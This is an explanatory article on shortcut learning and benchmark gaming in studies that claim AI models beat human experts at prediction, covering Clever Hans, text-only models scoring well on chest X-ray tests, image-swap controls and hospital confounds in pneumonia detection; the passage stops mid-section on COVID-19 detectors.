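# Shortcut Learning and Benchmark Gaming in Claims That AI Models Beat Experts at Prediction

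## What the claim says and what a shortcut is

Many studies compare artificial intelligence (AI) models with human experts at predicting things such as the disease on a scan, the verdict of a court, the outcome of an election or the result of an experiment. The headline finding is that the model was right more often. That finding can report the scores correctly and still mislead readers about the model's skill. For example, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a text-only model that beat radiologists on a chest X-ray test without receiving any images.

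Shortcut learning and benchmark gaming both contribute to results of this kind. In shortcut learning, a model comes to rely on a shortcut, which is a pattern that gives the right answer on a test but not in the situations the test is meant to represent. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score models. Researchers game a benchmark when they raise a model's score through their choice of test, attempts or reporting rather than by improving its predictions, whether or not they intend to.

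### From a score to a skill

A typical study uses cases whose answers the researchers already know, such as scans of patients who later had a biopsy. The model and a group of experts each answer, and both are scored. The experts' score is the expert baseline. If the model gets 77% and the doctors 70%, the result describes those scans and those doctors, but the published claim is usually that the model diagnoses better than doctors in general. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities.

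Psychologists faced this problem long ago with intelligence and personality tests. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies the idea to machine learning. It treats the inference from score to conclusion as a series of steps, where one failed step can undermine the conclusion even if the others are sound. A claim to have beaten experts depends on four such steps.

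The test has to measure the skill that the claim is about. A multiple-choice question about a patient resembles a consultation in some ways, but a doctor seeing a patient isn't given four answers to choose from. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

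The model must also have reached its answers from the intended evidence, such as the lung on the X-ray or the facts of the court case. A model that relies on a shortcut doesn't meet this requirement. People can easily overlook it because they tend to assume that anything that performs like an expert also works like one.

The experts also need to have had the same task as the model, with the same cases and information and a comparable chance to answer. Many benchmarks don't compare models with humans. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 32.4% of benchmarks included a human baseline.

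Finally, the result has to carry over to new cases. For cases of exactly the same kind, Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together suffice: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. With 100 questions, a lead of 77% to 70% could easily be luck, because the difference has a standard error of about 6 points if the two sides' errors are unrelated. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 2 points. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

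Extending the claim to other hospitals, courts or years requires more than this. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the main test of image recognition. They report that when researchers rebuilt its test set by imitating the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, although their ranking stayed the same. The stable ranking is reassuring for comparisons between models, but less so for comparisons with people, whose scores might not fall by the same amount when the pictures change.

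### Clever Hans

The classic example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a stallion that appeared to read, spell and calculate, tapping out its answers with a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited the horse in the early 1900s. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people, including a circus manager and a zoo director, concluded that there was no trickery.

In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments that settled the matter. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer, and alternated the two conditions so that nobody could blame a failure on tiredness or an unfamiliar setting. Hans read numbers from cards correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. To test addition, two people each whispered a number into the horse's ear. Hans gave the correct sum in 29 of 31 trials when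 the questioners knew it, and in 3 of 31 when each knew only one of the numbers.

Tests with large blinders then showed that the horse relied on sight. It answered 89% of questions correctly when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. The cue was a head movement. Questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly after asking a question and jerked their heads up very slightly when the taps reached the right number, and the horse then stopped. According to Pfungst, anyone who learned these signs could make the horse respond at will.

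More of the usual exhibitions would only have added to Hans's record without exposing this, because the questioner knew the answer in all of them. Hans had a remarkable ability to notice movements that most people missed, but it was useless for arithmetic when he couldn't see the questioner.

### Shortcuts in machine learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut in machine learning as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. Later work has built on this definition. The paper's simplest demonstration is a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on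 new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the objects were and ignored their shape.

The usual test could not have revealed this. Researchers normally split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other, so any pattern that runs through the first part also runs through the second. A model could sort the stars and moons by position, by shape, or by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and pass the test with any of these rules. To find out which rule it learned, researchers need pictures for which the rules give different answers.

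A network can settle on position when shape would also work because training reinforces any feature that reduces errors, and the labels don't specify which one the researchers intended. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, gives two common reasons why networks learn the shortcut: it is often easier to learn than the intended feature, and often less noisy.

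Whether a regularity counts as a shortcut depends on what the model is for. The survey gives the example of a model that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds by the background. Waterbirds are found on water more often, so the correlation exists in nature, but it fails for a duck on a lawn. If the aim were to classify habitats, the background would be the right cue. In comparisons with experts, a model may pick up a sign of disease that no doctor has noticed, and if the sign holds up in new patients, it is a discovery. A cue that experts don't recognize is therefore worth investigating, but it is a shortcut only if it fails in the intended setting.

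Several neighbouring terms are easily mixed up with this one:

- A **confound** is a feature tied to the answer only because of how researchers collected the data, for instance a photographer's signature that appears on all the waterbird pictures and none of the others. It is a common source of shortcuts. (In causal statistics a confounder is, more narrowly, a common cause of two things.)
- **Leakage** is information in the input that would not exist at the moment of a real prediction, such as a note about treatment in a record from which a model is supposed to predict the diagnosis. A model can exploit it as a shortcut, but the fault lies in the timing.
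- **Contamination** is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer without having found any general rule, good or bad.
- Benchmark gaming needs no flaw in the model or the data. A team that tries twenty versions of a system and reports the best one has raised its score even if every version is only guessing.

### How a cue beats an expert

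A shortcut does not have to work on every question to produce an impressive result. Let *c* be the share of questions that contain a cue, *r* the cue's reliability (how often it points to the right answer) and *g* the rate at which guessing succeeds on the remaining questions. Then

accuracy = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *g*

Suppose each question has two options, so that *g* is 0.5, and 60% of the questions contain a cue that is right 95% of the time. A model that follows the cue when there is one and guesses otherwise has an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.57 + 0.20 = 0.77. Without using any knowledge of the subject, it would beat experts who scored 70% by working through the evidence.

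The cue adds *c* × (*r* − *g*) to the guessing rate, here 27 points. A cue that is always right need only appear in a little over 40% of the questions for the model to pass experts who score 70%. More answer options lower the model's total score. With four options, the guessing rate is 25% and the original cue yields 67%. Real models often have some ability as well. If the model could answer 60% of the cue-free two-option questions correctly, skill and the shortcut together would raise its total to 81%.

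Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, measured these quantities in a real benchmark. Each item gave a claim and a reason, and the task was to choose which of two statements connected them. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 77% in its best run, three points below the average for untrained people. The strongest single cue was the word "not". It appeared in only one of the two statements in 64% of the items, and that statement was correct in 61% of those cases. By the formula, using this word alone would give an accuracy of about 57%. Niven and Kao attributed the rest of BERT's score to a combination of many weaker cues, including common words like "is" and "do". They then added a mirror image of every item, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that each cue appeared equally often in right and wrong answers.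 BERT's best result fell to 53%. The formula is a simplification because it covers one cue at a time, and a search for a single giveaway word would have missed most of the problem.

A model with real skill and a model that uses a cue can get the same total score. The comparison below uses the two-option example and assumes the skilled model does equally well on all questions.

| | Questions with the cue (60%) | Questions without the cue (40%) | Whole test | New cases without the cue |
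|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model relying on the cue | 95% | 50% | 77% | 50% |
| Model with the skill | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% |

If a study reports only the score on the whole test, readers cannot tell which row applies. Splitting the questions by cue would show them, but someone first has to suspect the cue. In new cases, the cue can also become misleading rather than just uninformative. If it pointed the wrong way 95% of the time, the first model's accuracy on the same mix of questions would be 23%.

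Geirhos and colleagues argue that researchers should never attribute to high-level abilities what shortcut learning can adequately explain. They adapted this rule from animal psychology, where Lloyd Morgan warned in 1903 against crediting animals with higher mental processes when lower ones explain their behaviour. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a model has the skill, but it does not establish that the model lacks it. Geirhos and colleagues accept that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities. If a cue could have produced the score, the question stays open until someone runs a test that separates the two explanations.

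### Four ways of keeping score

Most comparisons between AI models and experts use one of four measures. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes these four and many others.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of cases with the right answer | If 90 of 100 patients are healthy, answering "healthy" every time scores 90% |
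| Balanced accuracy | The average of the share of sick patients identified and the share of healthy patients cleared | The same rule identifies 0% of the sick and clears 100% of the healthy, which averages 50% |
| AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The chance that a random sick patient gets a higher risk estimate than a random healthy one; 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect | Sick patients get 0.8 and 0.4, healthy ones 0.5 and 0.1: three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75 |
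| Brier score | The average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0; lower is better | A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 |

Accuracy can make a rule look better than it is if the rule simply gives the more common answer. AUC depends only on the order of the estimates, so dividing every patient's estimated risk by 100 would leave it unchanged. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a woman very likely to have ovarian cancer would then appear to be safe. The Brier score does penalize that error, but it also varies with how common the event is. Giving every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half of them are sick and 0.09 when a tenth are. A Brier score therefore means little without a simple baseline, which is the score of a trivial rule or small statistical model on the same questions.

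Switching measures does not remove a shortcut, however. Suppose that half the patients in a test are sick, and that an irrelevant mark appears on 90% of the sick patients' scans and 10% of the healthy patients' scans. A model that uses only the mark, and predicts a 90% risk of sickness when it is present and a 10% risk when it is absent, has an accuracy of 90%, a balanced accuracy of 90%, an AUC of 0.90 and a Brier score of 0.09.

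## Answering from the wording of the question

The wording of a test question can give away its answer. People who take multiple-choice exams know that the longest option is often right and that options containing "always" or "never" are often wrong. Language models readily pick up such signs, along with many that people would not notice. Researchers can check for this with a partial-input control, a test that withholds the evidence the model is supposed to need, such as the X-ray in a question about one. If the model still scores well above chance, it must be getting answers from the rest of the input.

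### Sentence pairs and arguments

An early and influential case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a standard test from 2015, researchers showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false.

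In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It labeled 67% of the SNLI test items correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, a later test with more varied texts, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for always choosing the most common label.

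The cues came from the workers' habits. To contradict a caption quickly, many wrote "nobody", "no" or "never", or said that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. For true sentences, they replaced specific words with general ones like "animal". For sentences that might be true, they added a purpose or a cause, which made those sentences longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their sample caption was "Two dogs are running through a field" and their sample true sentence was "There are animals outdoors".

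Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items by whether the one-sentence classifier had got them right. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93% on the items the classifier had solved, 73% on the others, and 86.5% overall. The 73% was still far above chance, even though the obvious cues in those items were absent or misleading. The model had probably learned something about how the two sentences relate, but less than its overall score suggested.

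The argument test on which BERT came within three points of untrained people had the same weakness. Before balancing the cue words, Niven and Kao gave BERT only the two candidate statements, without the claim or the reason, and its best run still reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, so they concluded that cues accounted for all of BERT's 77%. This sum is imprecise because each figure is the best of 20 runs, and the median run did worse with the reason than without it. BERT's fall to chance on the balanced test is stronger evidence that it relied on cues.

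Stronger models have since replaced BERT, but they don't remove the problem, because they are also better at finding cues. BERT, for example, relied less than simpler models on the word "not" and more on subtle combinations of words.

### Options, base rates and automatic question writers

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question can also provide cues to the answer. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,706 questions from six tests that combine medical images with text. Thirteen configurations of openly available models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full question, 54.0% without the image and 29.7% with only the answer options. A guesser trained on the options and a few details such as the dataset's name reached 58% on one test, where chance was 20%.

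To test whether models use cues in the wording of a question, Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the options as lightly as possible while keeping the same right answer. In 306 questions where the right option had been longer or more specific than the others, removing that difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. The models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, which is consistent with the old wording having led them to avoid the options that were edited. Removing absolute words like "always" from wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The edits may also have made some options more medically plausible, which could explain some of these losses.

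A model can also use base rates to raise its score, by giving the more common answer. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes this problem in early tests of image understanding, where models relied on the answer that usually went with a question. It also describes a remedy from 2017, when a new version of the main test paired the same question with similar pictures that had different answers.

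In medicine, however, a text-only score does not come entirely from shortcuts, because a patient's age, symptoms and history are real evidence that a doctor would also use. Wang and colleagues therefore judge each cue by the question it appears in. A revealing history is fair evidence when the claim is that a model can diagnose a patient from the whole case, but when the claim is that it reads scans better than radiologists, the model can use that history to score well without being better at reading scans.

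Language models now write many test questions, and their wording follows patterns, just as the online workers' did. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the one-sentence experiment on sentence pairs written by language models and again found that many of the labels could be predicted from one sentence. Classifiers trained on pairs from one language model did much better on pairs from other language models than on human-written ones, which suggests that the models share some patterns. A large test written by a single model may be especially easy to answer from wording alone, because its training questions contain so many examples of that model's patterns.

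### Winning a chest X-ray test without X-rays

Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) built the *ReXVQA* test by using the language model GPT-4o to turn radiologists' written reports into about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. GPT-4o worked from the reports alone. Radiologists reviewed samples and helped improve GPT-4o's instructions after an early review found that 10.8% of 120 questions had more than one valid answer. The checks that Pal and colleagues list cover format, medical accuracy, difficulty and agreement with the image, but not whether a model could answer without the image.

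On 200 sampled cases, the medical model MedGemma scored 83.8%, and three radiology residents scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. Pal and colleagues presented this as the first time AI had consistently outperformed experts at interpreting chest X-rays.

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer ReXVQA's questions from the text alone. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA's public training set, with all the images removed. The model has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading systems. It came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions.

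On held-out questions, this "super-guesser" outscored all the frontier image-and-text models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations describing findings on X-rays it had never received, and these were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

The result removes the support for the original claim, because beating radiologists on ReXVQA isn't evidence of better X-ray reading if a model can do it without the X-rays. MedGemma may still have read the images well, but we can't tell from its score.

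### Frontier models without the images

The super-guesser had special training on the test's format. Asadi and colleagues also tested some of the strongest general models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They first asked the models 200 questions about images they had not attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. For example, when asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro replied that there were 98 people.

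They then ran four models on six established benchmarks, once normally and once with the same instructions but no images. To compare the two runs they defined a mirage-score:

mirage-score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models' average mirage-scores were between 70% and 80%. These scores overstate how much of the models' performance came from the text, because they include lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 45% without images and 60% with them on four-option questions. Its mirage-score is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model is 20 points above chance without images and 35 points above chance with them, and 20 ÷ 35 is only 0.57. The distortion is worse with yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 80% with images and can only guess at random without them has a mirage-score of 50 ÷ 80, or about 0.63, although it gets no information from the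 text.

Asadi and colleagues report enough counts to make this correction for three models on two of the benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM (medical questions with five options) and MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with four options).

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage-score | Same ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
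| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Even after correction, a model given no image achieved between about a third and two thirds of the above-chance score. But the counts don't fit the study's statement that in every case the accuracy without images was larger than the accuracy gained by adding them. For Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, images added 39.9 points to a score of 37.9% without them.

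How researchers ask the question also affects accuracy. In the runs above, the models were not told that the image was missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Across the 30 subjects of MMMU-Pro, the model scored higher when answering as if an image were present in 23, higher when openly guessing in five, and the same in two.

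They infer that a model has two ways of working, and that it doesn't use hidden patterns in the test when it is openly guessing. This is possible, but they tested only one model and one change of prompt, and the new prompt also asked the model to write out its reasons. The instruction may have made the model more cautious, which could explain some of the drop. Whatever the mechanism, a partial-input control should keep the ordinary instructions, because a control that asks for a guess can miss part of the problem.

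In the table, adding the images raised accuracy by 17 to 40 points, so the frontier models must make some use of them. Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim otherwise. But it is impossible to tell from a single answer whether the image played a part. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of the models' internal activity, therefore had to use a proxy, labelling an answer as mirage-like when it closely resembled the answer the model gave without the image.

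*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that a form of reinforcement learning improved a model's accuracy on medical image questions while reducing its dependence on the image. A rising score therefore does not necessarily mean that a model relies more on the images.

### Cleaning up the questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy, B-Clean, that works on existing benchmarks. Researchers give every model they want to compare the questions without the images, and delete each question that at least one model gets right. They can also train a text-only guesser and delete the questions it solves. They then compare the models, with images, on the remaining questions. When Asadi and colleagues applied the basic version with three models, it removed 74% to 77% of the questions on each of three benchmarks, and the ranking of the models changed on two of them.

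Many of the deleted questions were probably sound. If three models guess independently at random, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, on a five-option question and 58% on a four-option question. B-Clean could therefore discard about half of a flawless benchmark by chance, though it would discard less if the models tended to make the same guesses.

The questions left after cleaning are also unrepresentative. On MicroVQA, a test about microscope images with up to five options per question, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the cleaned one, below the 20% expected from random guessing on five-option questions. The procedure keeps only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so whenever the model repeats its earlier answer, it is wrong again. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures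 or using them for models that took no part in the cleaning. Comparing the scores with those of radiologists would be particularly misleading, because radiologists' wrong guesses played no part in choosing the questions.

Wang and colleagues found a similar effect when they used filtering and rewriting to produce a set of 1,000 questions less open to shortcuts. Models given only the text scored 5.2%, far below chance. Models scored slightly higher with the image and options alone (28.5%) than with the full question (26.6%), perhaps because the wording of the remaining questions tended to mislead them.

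Deleting examples can also create new cues. If researchers drop all the contradictions that contain "no", the word becomes a sign that a sentence is *not* a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out this problem and suggested balancing cues across the possible answers instead, as Niven and Kao did with their mirrored arguments. Even a test that models cannot pass without the image may contain other shortcuts, including some in the image itself.

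Another line of work, which includes *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), trains models to refuse when the image is blank or belongs to a different case. That would protect a patient whose scan failed to upload, but when the right image is present, a model could still use the wording of a benchmark question that gives away its answer.

### Swapping the image

Taking the image away puts a model in an unusual situation, and its score may then depend mostly on its default answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three models that normally used the image then said "no" whenever they answered a question about whether a finding was present, so their accuracy was the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct.

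Lotfinia and colleagues relied mainly on a swap test, which replaces the evidence while the question stays the same. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to eight systems with openly available weights. Most of the questions asked whether a particular finding, such as fluid around the lung, was present. For each of these they made two swaps:

- In the same-label swap, the new X-ray came from another patient for whom the right answer was the same. The share of the system's correct answers that stayed unchanged is the unrelated-image answer rate.
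- In the opposite-label swap, the new X-ray came from a patient for whom the right answer was the reverse. The share of correct answers that changed is the opposite-label flip rate.

An erratic system would change many answers whatever image it received, so the share of answers that changed under the opposite-label swap could mislead on its own. Lotfinia and colleagues account for this instability by subtracting the share that changed under the same-label swap. A system that answers from the question alone scores zero, even if it answers many questions correctly. MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 53.5% of its correct answers when the label reversed and 23.9% when it did not, a difference of 29.6 points.

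| System | Accuracy, all questions | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (receives no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

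(The difference for Gemma-4-26B covers only questions that it answered under both swaps, so it departs slightly from the subtraction.)

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" whatever X-ray it received. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the label stayed the same as when it reversed. The other three models in the table that received images did use them, but when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, they kept roughly half of the answers they had gotten right. A simple classifier that saw only the image did best, with a difference of 41.8 points. Every system fell into the same category on a second collection of X-rays, CheXpert.

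The text-only model in the last row shows that a system can score well on some questions by relying on a base rate. It answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings. On a group of 452 questions for which the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, ahead of every multimodal model that used the image. On another group, in which "yes" was right slightly less than half the time, it scored 46.4%, worse than always answering "no". Where the answer depended on the X-ray, the best multimodal model beat the text-only model by 10.4 points of balanced accuracy. The images therefore helped that multimodal model, but far less than its score of 68.8% might suggest to someone who assumed that every correct answer came from the X-ray.

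The same study compared the systems with board-certified radiologists, and the result again depended on the mix of answers. Two radiologists read 200 cases, half with the finding in question and half without. They scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored from 50% to 73%. Every system did significantly worse than both radiologists. The systems that used the image were especially prone to false alarms, reporting a finding in 40% to 49% of the cases that had none.

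Three radiologists scored 81%, 74% and 59% on a second set of 80 cases, all of which had the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B still answered "yes" to everything and scored 100%. A study using only those cases could have reported that AI outperforms radiologists.

The balanced comparison is good evidence that these systems were worse than radiologists at these questions, but Lotfinia and colleagues did not test the strongest proprietary models.

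A swap test also doesn't show which part of the image a model uses. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement X-rays on the finding in question, but the X-rays could still differ in other findings, in medical devices or in how staff had taken them. The team also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed between 17.5% and 33.5% of the correct answers of the three multimodal models that used the image. Some of the unchanged answers may have relied on real signs of disease outside the marked area, since on the balanced set the two radiologists changed only 38% and 13% of their correct answers when the area was hidden. Others may have relied on image features unrelated to the disease.

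## Recognising the hospital or the scanner instead of the disease

An X-ray carries traces of the place, the machine and the year, as well as signs of disease. These traces become a confound when sick and healthy patients come from different places, machines or years. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes how this can happen. Most of its chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Such patients often have pneumonia, while few outpatients do, so any feature of the image that reveals the portable machine also predicts pneumonia.

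Some of these traces are easy to see, such as the small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, which varies in style between hospitals. Others are subtle, such as the way a hospital processes or compresses its files. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours, so that air looked white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through images by hand. By then, their network had identified the correct department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

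### CheXNet and the four radiologists

An influential early claim that a network could read chest X-rays better than doctors came from Stanford University. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, trained a network on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Four Stanford radiologists labeled 420 images that the network had not trained on. The study compared them with the network on F1, the harmonic mean of the share of pneumonia calls that are correct and the share of pneumonia cases that a reader finds. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though one of them scored 0.442. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between CheXNet and the radiologists' average was 0.005 to 0.084.

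The study had no independent record of who had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each of five readers, four radiologists and the network CheXNet, by agreement with the other four. Including the network raised the radiologists' average score. F1 is the same whichever of two readers is treated as correct, so the radiologists' agreement with CheXNet averaged 0.435, which was also CheXNet's own score. The radiologists' overall average of 0.387 then implies that they agreed with one another at only about 0.37.

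The low agreement among doctors is a more serious problem. A network trained on many doctors' reports may come close to their average opinion, which usually matches an individual doctor's opinion better than another doctor's does. CheXNet could therefore have outscored the doctors without finding more true cases of pneumonia.

Critics also questioned the training labels, which software had extracted from written reports. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner found labeling problems in ChestX-ray14, some significant, according to Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think*. According to HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now*, he also asked whether "pneumonia" meant an appearance on the X-ray or a diagnosis in the patient. The two differ because doctors also use the patient's other signs to diagnose pneumonia.

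Errors in the training labels can't have inflated the comparison directly, since the radiologists relabeled the test images. But the result shows only that, on 420 images from the same collection as its training data, CheXNet agreed with four radiologists somewhat more than they agreed with each other.

### How much the hospital alone predicts

Zech and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on 158,323 X-rays from three hospital systems. They examined whether such a network detects pneumonia reliably but did not compare it with radiologists, so their results are only indirect evidence about whether it beats doctors.

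The share of images labeled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana University's hospital network. Part of the gap may come from the labeling software used for Mount Sinai, which counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A network trained to recognize the source hospital was right for 99.98% of Mount Sinai's test images, 99.95% of NIH's and 95.6% of Indiana's. Covering the metal token would not have hidden the source, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

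A simple baseline shows how valuable this information is. Suppose a rule labels every Mount Sinai patient sick and every NIH patient healthy. Of the 15,868 images with pneumonia, 14,515 came from Mount Sinai, so the rule's true positive rate is 91.5%. Of the 138,648 images without pneumonia, 27,881 came from Mount Sinai, so its false positive rate is 20.1%. For a yes-or-no rule,

AUC = ½ + (true positive rate − false positive rate) ÷ 2 = 0.5 + (0.915 − 0.201) ÷ 2 = 0.857

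Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 on their test images with a rule that used only the hospital each image came from. The rule would be useless within either hospital because it gives every patient there the same answer.

A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test set, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. AUC is the share of sick–healthy pairs in which a model ranks the sick patient higher, so sorting the pairs by hospital helps to explain why the combined figure is higher. The last column below shows a hypothetical model that has the network's measured AUC within each hospital but ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient.

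| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Share of all pairs | Right order: hospital-only rule | Right order: hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | 50% | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | 50% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | | 100% | 85.7% | 92.9% |

(Ties count as half right. The shares come from the full dataset, so the totals differ slightly from those for the test set.)

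The hypothetical model's AUC of 0.929 is almost identical to the real network's. On these pooled images, such a network could beat radiologists who judged only the lungs, even if it was no better than them on images from either hospital alone.

A further experiment makes it likely that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, which the match alone does not prove. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the trained network had an AUC of 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same hospitals but was 0.641 on images from Indiana.

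Other imaging studies can run a similar control by giving a classifier only the acquisition data, such as the hospital, scanner, ward and date. If this classifier scores high, a model could get much of its score without detecting the disease, although the image model may not have used the same information.

### Testing at another hospital

External validation, which tests a model on data from a place or source that contributed nothing to its training, can expose a confound specific to the training hospitals. When Zech and colleagues trained the network only on NIH images, its AUC fell from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. When they trained it at Mount Sinai, its AUC was 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. In Indiana, the NIH-trained network scored 0.725 and the Mount Sinai-trained network scored 0.756, but only 39 images there showed pneumonia, too few to tell whether the drops in Indiana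 were real.

The network trained on data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set but only 0.815 in Indiana. That was still higher than either single-hospital network achieved there, so pooling the data had not obviously made it worse at detecting pneumonia. The main problem was that the combined test score overstated how well the network could perform elsewhere.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained detectors on infected patients' X-rays from one source and uninfected patients' X-rays from another, so the source predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this situation in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020 preprint, published in 2021). They combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with the NIH collection.

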